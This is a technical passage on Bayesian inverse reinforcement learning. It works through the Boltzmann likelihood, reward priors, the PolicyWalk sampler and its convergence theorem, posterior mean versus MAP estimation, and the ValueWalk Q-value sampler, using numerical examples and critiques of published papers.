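where the sum runs over all the actions a' available in the state. Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.5, and β = 2. The exponentials are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, so the demonstrator picks the better action with probability 7.39/10.11 = 0.73. With β = 0 it would choose at random, and with β = 10 it would pick the better action 99.3% of the time. The experimenter has to supply β, and a wrong value distorts the posterior.

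Bayes' rule then gives

P(R|demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ|sᵢ,R),

where P(R) is the prior and the product runs over the recorded pairs. The record also shows which state followed each action, but those transition probabilities are the same under every reward and cancel.

Suppose the demonstrator visits our two-action state five times and picks the first action four times. Under a reward that gives Q-values of 1.0 and 0.5, this record has probability 0.73⁴ × 0.27 = 0.077. The probability is 0.031 under a reward that makes the actions equally good, and 0.004 under one that reverses the two Q-values. If the three rewards were equally likely beforehand, their posterior probabilities are 69%, 28% and 3%.

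Ramachandran and Amir (2007) mishandle the denominator in the Boltzmann formula. They write each factor as exp(β Q*) divided by a normalising constant, then drop the constant because their sampler only needs ratios of probabilities. But the denominator does not generally cancel in those ratios, because it contains the Q-values of all the actions, which change with the reward.

Sam's weekends show how much the denominator matters. Suppose we see a healthy Sam party once, with β = 1, and compare the true reward with a candidate in which relaxing while healthy is worth 9 instead of 7. Relaxing is better under the candidate, so a healthy Sam would party only 14% of the time, against 65% under the true reward. The observation should therefore favour the true reward by more than four to one. But the candidate also makes Sam's future weekends more pleasant, which raises the Q-value of partying from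 35.71 to 40.38. Without the denominator, the same observation would favour the candidate by a factor of about 106.

When rewards depend only on the state, raising a state's reward never lowers any Q-value. With a uniform prior, the formula without its denominator is therefore highest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the demonstrator did. The paper's good results would be surprising if its program had used this formula, so the mistake may be only in the written derivation.

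### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors and recommend choosing one to suit the problem. Under most of these priors, each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution.

The uniform prior gives equal density to every reward between −R_max and R_max. For users who don't want to choose a maximum, the paper suggests P(R) = 1 for all rewards. This "improper" prior doesn't integrate to one, which is harmless if the data are informative enough to give the posterior a finite integral, but here they often aren't. In a process that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so without some limit on the rewards, the posterior would spread evenly over infinitely many constants and could not be normalised.

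Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems where most states have a reward near zero. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/b), where b sets the width, and has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace density is 1.8 times as high at zero and about 400 times as high at a reward of 5. The Laplace prior is therefore a better fit for a world with many unimportant states and a few very important ones.

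For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, the paper proposes a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. Its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1−x)), where x = r/R_max. This density is symmetric, with about 20% of the probability in the lowest tenth of the range and 20% in the highest tenth, so it describes a world with as many goal states as ordinary ones. A Beta distribution with unequal exponents would match the paper's description of a few goals.

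The remaining prior links neighbouring states. It borrows its form from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. If J is negative, neighbours tend to have similar rewards. For example, if J = −0.5, H = 0 and two neighbouring states can only have rewards of +1 or −1, their rewards are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to agree as to disagree. A positive H makes low rewards more likely everywhere. With this prior, behaviour near one state also changes the reward estimates for states the demonstrator never visited.

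### How PolicyWalk works

No formula gives the mean of this posterior, even for a uniform prior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. They lay a grid with spacing δ over the space of rewards, so that each grid point is a complete reward function. PolicyWalk then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point, which changes the reward of one state by δ.
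3. Calculate the Q-values of the current policy π under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now beats the one π chooses, run policy iteration, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise keep π.
5. Divide the posterior density of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Accept the proposal with that probability, or always if the ratio is above one. After a rejection, stay at the current reward and count it again.
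6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 saves a lot of computation without introducing any error. A policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on it, so when the check finds no better action, the Q-values of π are already the optimal Q-values for the proposed reward. When the check finds a better action, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

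Two steps in Sam's case show both possibilities. Sam's rewards depend on the action as well as the state, but the procedure is the same. Suppose we have seen Sam party three times while healthy. We set β = 1 and δ = 0.5, use a uniform prior, and start the chain at the true reward. The proposals in both steps happen to lower the reward for partying while healthy.

| Reward for partying while healthy | Is the previous policy still optimal? | Chance that a healthy Sam parties | Probability of the three parties | Chance of accepting the move |
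|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | – | 65.0% | 0.275 | – |
| 9.5 | Yes | 55.9% | 0.175 | 64% |
| 9 | No | 45.3% | 0.093 | 53% |

At 9.5, partying is worth 33.93 under the old policy and relaxing 33.69, so the program skips policy iteration. At 9, relaxing is worth more, 32.29 compared with 32.14 for partying. Policy iteration then changes Sam's action when healthy from partying to relaxing, recalculates the values, and stops because no further change helps. The program would always accept a proposal to move from 9 back to 9.5, because the move makes the observed parties more probable.

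If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each grid point in proportion to that point's posterior density. The visited rewards are then samples from the posterior, to within the grid's resolution. Ramachandran and Amir report the mean of these samples as the estimate, rather than the most probable reward.

### The convergence theorem and what its condition restricts

PolicyWalk could take impossibly long to converge, because if each of N states can take 20 reward values, the grid has 20^N points. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), provided that the prior is uniform and the largest allowed reward, R_max, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N as N grows.

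The proof uses a 1993 result by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan about random walks on a grid. Their bound on the number of steps is useful if the logarithm of the density is nearly concave, so that the walk doesn't have to cross deep valleys between separate peaks. On the line between any two points, the log density may dip below linear interpolation by at most some amount D. The bound contains the factor e^(2D), so D has to stay small.

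For a fixed policy, Q-values are linear in the reward, so they have no dip. Optimal Q-values are at least as high as those of any fixed policy, and both lie between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). Each demonstration therefore contributes at most 2βR_max/(1−γ) to D. For N demonstrations, D ≤ 2βN R_max/(1−γ), and N cancels if R_max is proportional to 1/N. The proof thus also assumes that the number of demonstrations grows no faster than the number of states, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

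The derivation leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, but D is still bounded with the denominator included if all rewards are this small, because the logarithm of the normalised likelihood can then vary only by a bounded amount over the whole space.

The condition on R_max is more troublesome because it weakens the evidence from the demonstrations. If β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards also shrinks the gaps between Q-values, which makes the demonstrator's actions nearly random under the model. With 64 states, R_max = 1/64, γ = 0.9 and β = 2, the demonstrator picks the better of two actions at most 64% of the time, even under the most extreme reward the prior allows. With 1,000 states and R_max = 1/1,000, the figure is 51%. Each recorded action then provides almost no information about the reward, and the posterior is easy to sample partly because it differs so little from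 the prior. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the condition "is not really a restriction", because we can multiply the estimated rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but multiplying the mean by 1,000 doesn't recover the lost evidence.

Raising β in proportion to N would restore the demonstrator's reliability, but D would then also grow in proportion to N, and the bound on the number of steps would grow exponentially. Even when the condition holds, the constant is enormous. In the 64-state example with 64 demonstrations, the bound on D is 40, so the factor e^(2D) is about 5 × 10³⁴. This is an upper limit, and PolicyWalk may converge much faster in practice, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long to run it when demonstrations are informative.

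### Why the cost grows with the number of states

Each proposal changes the reward of only one state, so sampling the whole reward takes more proposals when there are more states. If each state's reward can range over 20 grid points, a random walk needs roughly 20² = 400 moves to cross that range. With 64 states, only one proposal in 64 concerns a given state, so a nearly independent sample takes about 25,000 proposals even if the program accepts them all. With 1,000 states, it takes about 400,000. Larger steps would cover the range faster, but as Bajgar and colleagues point out, the sampler often rejects large random jumps, while small ones produce strongly correlated samples.

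Each proposal also takes more computation as the number of states, N, grows. If the policy doesn't change, raising one state's reward by δ raises every other state's value by δ times the expected discounted number of visits to the state whose reward changed. This takes little work, because a program can store and reuse the visit counts. If the policy does change, the program has to solve a new set of N linear equations. A general-purpose solver needs on the order of N³ operations, so going from 10 states to 1,000 multiplies the work by about a million. Solving the equations takes less work when each state has few possible transitions. However, policy changes also tend to become more frequent in larger environments, because two actions are more likely to be nearly tied somewhere.

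The number of states can grow quickly. A situation with m yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key or whether a door is locked, has 2^m states, so ten features give 1,024. If the state includes a continuous quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, no finite table can list every state, so this kind of exact planning can't be used. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with the original one in small gridworlds but leaves the original out of its larger environments because of the computation it requires.

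### The 2007 experiments

Despite the computation this requires, Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk with Ng and Russell's algorithm on problems with up to 1,000 states. PolicyWalk did substantially better on both reward distance and policy loss, even though the simulated demonstrators made mistakes.

It is unclear why the Bayesian method did better. The Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes and Ng and Russell's algorithm doesn't, so part of the advantage may come from tolerating imperfect demonstrators rather than from averaging over a posterior. Testing a non-Bayesian method that picked the single best reward under the same likelihood would have separated the two explanations. The paper doesn't give β, the grid spacing or the number of samples. With 1,000 states, the chain may have been far from converged, in which case the plotted results don't reflect the exact posterior, though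 the sample mean can still be a useful estimate.

The 16-state check tests the posterior more directly by comparing PolicyWalk's samples with rewards that reproduce the observed trajectory. These reference rewards depend on the simulated demonstrator, not the Boltzmann formula, so the similarity between the two scatter plots is mild evidence for the likelihood as well as the sampler. The check only works for small problems and short records. If a random reward had a one-in-two chance of reproducing each action, about one in 1,000 rewards would reproduce a ten-step trajectory and about one in a billion would reproduce a thirty-step trajectory.

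Ramachandran and Amir also tested the Ising prior in simulated adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Neighbouring states in these games often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. They generated dungeons of different sizes, filled them with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. The rewards inferred with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true rewards.

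We should expect this when the prior describes a real regularity in the environment, particularly for states the demonstrator never visits. The experiment doesn't show what happens when that regularity is absent. For instance, if a trap lies next to the treasure, a prior that favours similar neighbours would pull their estimated rewards together. The results also give only the distance between rewards, so we don't know how much the better prior improved the resulting behaviour.

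### Can a likelihood based on Q-values make updating irrational?

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 preprint by Mandyam, Li and colleagues, raises the more fundamental objection that using Q* in the likelihood may lead to irrational updates even if the Q-values are exact, and that the posterior may then settle in the wrong region. If this were right, an exact planner would not be enough to make the posterior trustworthy.

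The argument relies on Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, which asks how to update beliefs when a loss function, instead of a probability model, connects the data to the unknown quantity. The loss measures how badly each hypothesis fits an observation. Bissiri and colleagues require five things of an updating rule:

- Two observations must lead to the same posterior whether we process them together or one after the other.
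- Ruling out some hypotheses before the update must give the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
- If one observation gives a set of hypotheses a larger loss than another observation does, and the losses of all other hypotheses are the same, it must leave that set with a lower posterior probability.
- An observation with the same loss under every hypothesis must change nothing.
- Adding a constant to the loss must make no difference.

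They prove that the only rule meeting these requirements multiplies the prior by exp(−loss) and rescales. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, this is Bayes' rule.

Mandyam and colleagues offer a counterexample to show that a Q-based likelihood can violate the third requirement. An unknown number θ lies between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior. If θ is positive, the first observation has a loss of 1 and the second has a loss of 0.5. If θ is negative, both have zero loss. The first observation should therefore leave less probability on positive values than the second does. That probability is e^(−0.5)/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.378 after the second observation and e^(−1)/(1 + e^(−1)) after the first. The preprint gives the latter as 0.387, which would violate the requirement, but the correct value is 0.269, so the requirement holds and the counterexample fails.

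Different numbers wouldn't change this. If the loss goes up for some hypotheses and stays the same for the rest, multiplying by exp(−loss) always reduces the first group's share of the total weight. The five requirements restrict the updating rule, and an exponential rule satisfies them for any loss that gives a finite posterior, including one built from Q-values.

The normalised Boltzmann likelihood has an even stronger justification. For each state and reward, its action probabilities are positive and add up to one, so it is a proper conditional probability and the update is ordinary Bayesian inference. It does, however, violate the preprint's expectation that a lower Q-value should always mean a lower posterior probability. With β = 2, an action with a Q-value of 1.0 has a probability of 0.73 if the alternative is worth 0.5. If both actions are worth 2.0, its Q-value is higher but its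 probability is only 0.5. This is rational because a choice is evidence about how an action compares with the alternatives, and a high Q-value shared by every action does not explain why one was chosen.

The version without the denominator also meets the five requirements, with −βQ* as the loss. But this loss is smallest for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions as valuable as possible, which need not predict them. That is why seeing Sam party once could favour a reward under which Sam should have stayed in. The updating is coherent, but more demonstrations would concentrate the posterior on the reward that minimises this loss, even if that reward predicts the actions poorly.

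Both versions of the paper by Mandyam and colleagues also write the likelihood as the joint probability of a state and an action, proportional to exp(βQ*). Taken literally, this predicts which states the demonstrator visits as well as which actions it takes there. With β = 1, Sam would be about 150,000 times less likely to be sick and relaxing than healthy and partying. But if Sam always takes the better action, he is sick on three weekends out of eight. The states the demonstrator visits depend on the transition probabilities, so the likelihood should condition on the state and normalise over actions only.

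The main text of the published version, *KD-BIRL*, drops the argument about irrational updates but keeps two concerns that are more practical. Q* is hard to learn from a small number of demonstrations, and the likelihood may never approach the true one if the chosen family of functions can't represent Q*. Neither concern applies to PolicyWalk in a known, finite MDP, because the planner calculates Q* from the candidate reward and the transition probabilities, not from the demonstrations, and a table with one entry per state and action can represent any Q-function. Both apply when a neural network has to estimate the Q-values. The softmax of those estimates still produces valid probabilities, but they may not be the ones the candidate reward implies, in which case the Bayesian update is calculated correctly from the wrong likelihood.

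## Reporting one reward: posterior mean or most probable reward

PolicyWalk produces thousands of sampled rewards, but a robot can follow only one policy at a time. The usual solution is to reduce the posterior to a single reward and plan for that. Ramachandran and Amir recommended the posterior mean, which averages the samples entry by entry. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued for the reward with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They showed that planning with the mean can contradict the demonstrations even when planning with the MAP reward does not.

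### Why the mean minimises expected policy loss

The mean has a standard justification as an estimate, because it minimises the expected squared distance from the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it is also the right reward to plan with. Of all policies, the optimal policy for the posterior mean has the lowest expected policy loss, the return lost under the true reward. The proof takes three steps:

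1. Fix a policy π. Its value from a state is the expected discounted number of visits to each state, multiplied by that state's reward and added up. The visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so the value is linear in the reward.
2. The average of a linear function is the function of the average. The policy's average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the mean reward: E[V^π(s,R)] = V^π(s,E[R]).
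3. The policy loss is V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R). The choice of π doesn't affect the first term, so minimising the expected loss means maximising V^π(s,E[R]). The optimal policy for the mean reward does exactly that.

One planning problem therefore replaces a search over policies that would have to score each one against every sample.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem slightly too broadly, for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states. The proof works if we add the losses up or fix one starting state. If we care about the largest loss in any state, it can be better for several losses to occur under the same candidate reward than under different ones, and each state's average loss doesn't show whether they do. The theorem also concerns only averages, so a user who wants protection against bad cases needs a different criterion.

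The later paper *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that the mean remains the right reward to plan with in a new environment, even if the new policy must also stay within a cost budget. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to infinite state spaces with bounded returns. They also train a neural network, using squared error, on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and prove that its predictions approach the posterior mean given enough data and a flexible enough network. A user with such a dataset can therefore estimate the mean without running a sampler.

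### A chain where the mean contradicts the demonstrator

Choi and Kim's counterexample has five states in a row, s1 to s5, and a discount factor of 0.9. One action, called "advance" here, moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other, "reset", always takes it to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between. The optimal policy is to advance in every state, and the demonstrations always follow it.

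The learner knows that the three middle rewards are zero and that the other two lie between 0 and 1. The possible rewards therefore form a square, and only the ratio of R(s1) to R(s5) affects the optimal policy. The table gives the optimal policy for each range of this ratio, assuming a move off either end leaves the agent where it is.

| R(s1) divided by R(s5) | States where reset is the better action | Share of the square |
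|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | None | 13% |
| 0.26 to 0.32 | s1 | 3% |
| 0.32 to 0.40 | s1 and s2 | 4% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | s1, s2 and s3 | 10% |
| Above 0.60 | All five | 70% |

Choi and Kim first used Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true values of 0.1 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reset in s1, whereas the MAP reward gave the demonstrated policy. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean's policy reset in both s1 and s2, while the MAP reward still gave the demonstrated policy.

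The paper doesn't give β, but we can reproduce the uniform case with β = 1 and one recorded action per state. The posterior mean is roughly 0.25 for s1 and 0.64 for s5. Their ratio is 0.39, so resetting is better in s1 and s2. The MAP reward is 0 for s1 and 1 for s5, because advancing becomes more probable as R(s5) rises and R(s1) falls.

The mean ends up in the wrong row because the posterior gives some probability to rewards that don't make the demonstrated policy optimal. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which define what Choi and Kim call the policy's reward optimality region. If two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so does their average, so the mean can lie outside the region only if some of the posterior probability does. Here 87% of the square lies outside the region, and five observations don't rule those rewards out because a Boltzmann-rational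 demonstrator could have advanced by mistake.

The theorem still holds in this example. Starting from s1, an agent that resets stays there forever and collects ten times R(s1). Averaged over the posterior, this is worth about 2.5, compared with 1.9 for advancing everywhere. Under the true reward, resetting is worth only 1.0 and advancing 2.14. If both ends instead had a reward of 0.5, resetting would be worth 5.0 and advancing 2.3. Resetting gives up some return if the demonstrator chose well but avoids a larger loss if the demonstrator made mistakes. Choi and Kim ask for a reward that is consistent with the observed behaviour. That is reasonable if we trust the demonstrator, but then we should use a higher β in the likelihood. As β rises or demonstrations accumulate, the probability outside the region shrinks and the two estimates eventually lead to the same policy.

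The priors in the example also favour MAP. Choi and Kim point out that the posterior mean fails even though they set the prior mean to the true reward, but the prior mean equals the true reward only before they restrict the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the prior means are 0.47 for s1 and 0.54 for s5, which would make resetting optimal in every state. The prior's peak stays at the true reward, which helps MAP because it looks for the posterior's peak.

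The uniform prior is not neutral either. It gives a 70% chance to rewards for which resetting everywhere is optimal, and 13% to those that favour advancing everywhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that this kind of bias can arise under each of three common models of the demonstrator, and proposes a prior that is uniform over rewards with bounded state values and advantages. If the learner knows the action probabilities exactly, the mean under this prior has a simple formula for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, up to scale:

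R(s,a) = ln [π(a|s) / max π(a'|s)], where the maximum is over the actions a'.

An optimal policy for this reward is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment, so the conflict in the chain disappears. For Sam, the formula gives the short-sighted reward from the earlier table, which predicts ordinary weekends perfectly but fails to predict the change in flu season.

### Finding the MAP reward by gradient ascent

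To find the MAP reward, Choi and Kim start from some reward and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. This requires knowing how the optimal Q-values change with the reward. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, each Q-value is a fixed linear combination of the rewards, with expected discounted visits as coefficients, so the gradient can be computed with matrix operations. The gradient can jump where the optimal policy changes, but those boundaries take up no volume in the space of rewards.

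The costly parts are planning and inverting a matrix, and the reward optimality regions allow the program to reuse both:

1. Solve the MDP for the initial reward. Store the optimal policy and the inequalities that define its region.
2. Take a gradient step to a new reward.
3. Check whether the new reward satisfies the current policy's inequalities. If it does, keep the policy.
4. Otherwise, check the stored regions. If one contains the new reward, switch to its policy.
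5. If none does, solve the MDP again and store the new policy and its region.
6. Return to step 2.

In the chain, the program needs to plan only once to move anywhere with a ratio below 0.26. PolicyWalk stores only its current policy, so it has to plan again if it crosses a boundary and comes back. Choi and Kim report that storing policies and gradients made their method 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) uses the same technique when some of the demonstrator's behaviour is hidden from the learner.

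The larger saving comes from taking fewer steps, since climbing to one peak requires far fewer than sampling a whole distribution. The gradient method handled problems with 576 and 1,024 reward weights, for which Choi and Kim give no sampler results. But the posterior can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower one. Ramachandran and Amir had already objected that in such cases even the highest peak represents the posterior less well than the mean does.

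### Reward distance and policy loss in a gridworld

Choi and Kim compared the estimates on a 24×24 gridworld with a discount factor of 0.99, where moves fail 30% of the time and send the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 36 blocks, each with a single reward weight drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They gave each method ten trajectories of 50 steps from the optimal policy and averaged the results over ten such datasets. Weight error is the Euclidean distance between the inferred and true weights.

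The comparison included two non-Bayesian methods. Maximum margin planning searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a margin. Maximum entropy IRL assigns trajectories probabilities that grow exponentially with their total reward.

| Method | Prior | Weight error | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Correct Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
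| MAP | Correct Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Maximum margin planning | – | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum entropy | – | 6.05 | 0.33 |

The prior affects weight error much more than the choice between mean and MAP does. The two estimates are almost equally accurate under the Gaussian prior, and replacing it with a uniform prior multiplies the error by about four for the mean and five for MAP. On the larger problems, the accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the prior. With 576 weights, MAP with the Gaussian prior has an error of 2.40, and guessing zero for every weight would give about the same error if the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, which would put the error of the all-zero guess at 7.6, but 500 recorded steps could hardly estimate 576 weights well enough to reduce that to 2.4. The 0.1 is therefore probably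 a standard deviation, in which case the demonstrations added almost nothing to the accuracy of the individual weights.

A small weight error also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Maximum margin planning comes as close to the true weights as MAP with the correct prior, but its policy loss is 67 times as high. Maximum entropy has the largest weight error in the table but one of the smallest losses. MAP with a uniform prior has the smallest loss, although its weight error is more than five times that of MAP with the correct prior. That large error may arise because the demonstrator is optimal. Scaling up a reward that fits optimal behaviour makes the recorded actions more probable, so the MAP weights move towards the largest values allowed and away from the true weights, without changing the policy.

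The high loss of the posterior mean is harder to explain. If the true rewards come from the prior and the demonstrator follows the assumed model, the theorem implies that the exact posterior mean has an expected loss no higher than MAP's. Yet with the correct prior, the mean's loss was 2.21 and MAP's was 0.16. The model was wrong because its likelihood allowed for mistakes that this optimal demonstrator never made. The sampler may also have stopped too early, and with only ten datasets, the result could be due to chance. The mean's loss fell to 0.54 when the number of weights rose from 36 to 144, which is odd for a harder problem and suggests noise or poor convergence.

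A later comparison, Choi and Kim's *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), has the same difficulty. They again found a lower policy loss for MAP than for the sampled mean, but they fixed β at 1 although the demonstrator was optimal, and stopped the sampler after 20,000 iterations. With 144 weights and 20 possible values for each, a walk that changes one weight at a time needs roughly 58,000 proposals for a single nearly independent sample. When they instead estimated β along with the reward, the estimate was much higher than 1 and the policy loss fell significantly. These experiments support MAP as a practical choice when computation is limited, but they don't show that an exact posterior mean would do worse under the right model.

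The posterior mean did better than MAP in some of the 2011 comparisons, although Choi and Kim describe MAP as consistently better on both measures. With a uniform prior, the mean had the smaller weight error in all four settings where they ran both methods. On a 32×32 grid with 64 weights, it also had the smaller policy loss, 0.35 against 1.63 for MAP.

A simulated car race shows how a modest difference in weights can affect behaviour. The demonstrator's true weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.10 for driving fast. The posterior mean weights were 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP weights were 1.00 and 0.29. Both estimates gave too much weight to speed, and the speed reward encourages staying on the track. On average, the demonstrator reached the goal in 20.4 steps, the MAP policy in 24.8 and the policy for the posterior mean in 33.0.

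### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Many IRL algorithms maximise a score for how well a reward fits the demonstrations, sometimes minus a penalty on large rewards. Choi and Kim showed that several of these are equivalent to MAP estimation if we treat the exponential of the score as a likelihood and the exponential of the negative penalty as a prior.

| Algorithm | What the score measures | Equivalent prior |
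|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, from sampled trajectories | The demonstrator's estimated value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference in value | Gaussian |
| Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning | The learner's advantage over the demonstrator on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | How closely predicted action probabilities match observed ones | Uniform |
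| Maximum entropy IRL | Log probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

Ramachandran and Amir had earlier shown a similar equivalence. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior.

The equivalence is partly a change of notation, since we can write almost any score with a penalty in this form. Most of the scores are not log-probabilities of the recorded actions, so the resulting "posterior" is a loss-based update of the kind Bissiri and colleagues studied. The equivalence still helps expose hidden assumptions, for example in maximum margin planning without its loss function, the term that demands a margin. No policy can be worth more than the optimal one, so the score cannot exceed zero, apart from estimation error. A reward of zero everywhere reaches that maximum and is also at the peak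 of the Gaussian prior, so it is the MAP estimate. Because this reward makes every policy optimal, it gives no guidance about what to do.

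## Sampling values instead of rewards

Choi and Kim reduced planning time by searching for a single reward instead of sampling a whole distribution. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, still samples a distribution but doesn't run a planner inside the sampling loop. It samples tables of optimal Q-values and calculates the reward that corresponds to each table.

### From Q-values back to a reward

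The calculation uses the inverse Bellman equation, R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s',a')]. Suppose γ = 0.9, an action has an optimal Q-value of 5, and the best action in the next state has an optimal Q-value of 4. The reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. If the action can lead to several states, the 4 becomes an average of their highest Q-values, weighted by the probability of reaching each state.

Computing Q-values from rewards is much harder. We can't get the Q-value from a reward of 1.4 until we know what the next state is worth, and that depends on all the rewards that can follow. Value iteration took 37 sweeps to bring Sam's two state values within 0.01 of the truth, while going from Sam's four Q-values to the four rewards takes four subtractions.

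Any table of numbers contains the optimal Q-values for exactly one reward, and every reward has such a table. The sampler can therefore move freely among Q-values without proposing an impossible table, and it can reach every reward.

Several non-Bayesian methods use the same shortcut. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) works backwards through the MDP to recover a reward in closed form from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's action probabilities. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single Q-function that determines both a policy and a reward. It uses soft Q-values, which include a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) subtracts γV from Q at each recorded transition and trains a network to predict the results.

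These methods return a single reward, but the subtraction does not ensure that it is the right one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that IQ-Learn can always define a reward consistent with its Q-values, but needs an extra assumption to identify a unique one. ValueWalk has the same ambiguity and uses the prior to weight the possible rewards.

### One step of ValueWalk

For a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, each step goes as follows:

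1. Propose a new table of Q-values.
2. Find the best action in each state, and calculate the reward for every state and action with the inverse Bellman equation.
3. Calculate the prior density of that reward.
4. Multiply it by det(I − γP), a correction explained below.
5. Calculate the probability of the recorded actions by putting the proposed Q-values into the Boltzmann formula.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5 to get the posterior density, up to a constant. Compare it with the density of the current table, and accept or reject the proposal.

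The program saves the reward with each accepted table, so it collects samples of both. The matrix P in step 4 gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another if the agent takes the best action in the next state. With the Q-values and rewards written as vectors, step 2 becomes R = (I − γP)Q.

Suppose we again see Sam party three times while healthy, with β = 1. The chain is at the true Q-values and proposes raising the Q-value of partying while healthy by 1, from 35.71 to 36.71. This would make being healthy worth more, so immediate rewards would have to account for less of each Q-value.

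| | Healthy, relax | Healthy, party | Sick, relax | Sick, party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Q-value | 35.10 | 35.71 | 23.81 | 22.00 |
| Proposed Q-value | 35.10 | 36.71 | 23.81 | 22.00 |
| Current reward | 7.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Proposed reward | 6.24 | 10.44 | −0.40 | 1.92 |

Changing one Q-value changed all four rewards. Under independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the new rewards are 1.02 times as probable as the old ones. A healthy Sam would now party 83% of the time instead of 65%, which makes three parties in a row 2.12 times as probable. The best actions are the same, so the correction in step 4 doesn't change. The posterior density therefore rises by a factor of about 2.2. With simple random proposals, the program would always accept this move, and would accept the reverse move 46% of the time.

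The correction is necessary because the prior is a density over rewards, while the chain moves through Q-values. In an MDP with one state, one action and γ = 0.9, the reward is a tenth of the Q-value. A range of rewards one unit wide therefore corresponds to a range of Q-values ten units wide, so the density over Q-values is a tenth as high. The determinant, 0.1, supplies this factor. In larger problems, it measures how much the conversion from Q-values to rewards shrinks volumes. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that I − γP is invertible for any fixed policy, so the determinant is never zero.

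With a hard maximum, the determinant depends only on which action is best in each state. For Sam, it is 0.168 if the optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, and 0.064 if the optimal policy is the reverse. Without the correction, the sampler would overweight rewards that favour the reverse policy by a factor of 2.6 relative to rewards that favour the first. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to their samples. That makes sense when the demonstrations largely determine the optimal policy, because nearly all the samples then have the same determinant. The same result is less safe to assume when there are few demonstrations and many policies remain possible.

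Bajgar and colleagues also prove that the saved rewards can be used as samples from the posterior. They assume that the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it moves from any table A to any table B as often as from B to A. Because tables and rewards correspond one to one, the chain over rewards satisfies it too. If the chain can reach every region, the distribution of its samples approaches the exact posterior over rewards, and the sampler doesn't have to solve the MDP at any step.

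In practice, Bajgar and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with an average that gives most of its weight to the best action, because the maximum has a kink where two actions are tied. The average is slightly below the maximum, so the inferred rewards are slightly too high. For Sam, weights proportional to exp(Q) make the value of being healthy 0.22 too low, while weights proportional to exp(10Q) reduce the error to 0.001. A second error arises because the determinant treats the weights as fixed, although they vary with the Q-values. Both errors vanish as the average approaches the maximum.

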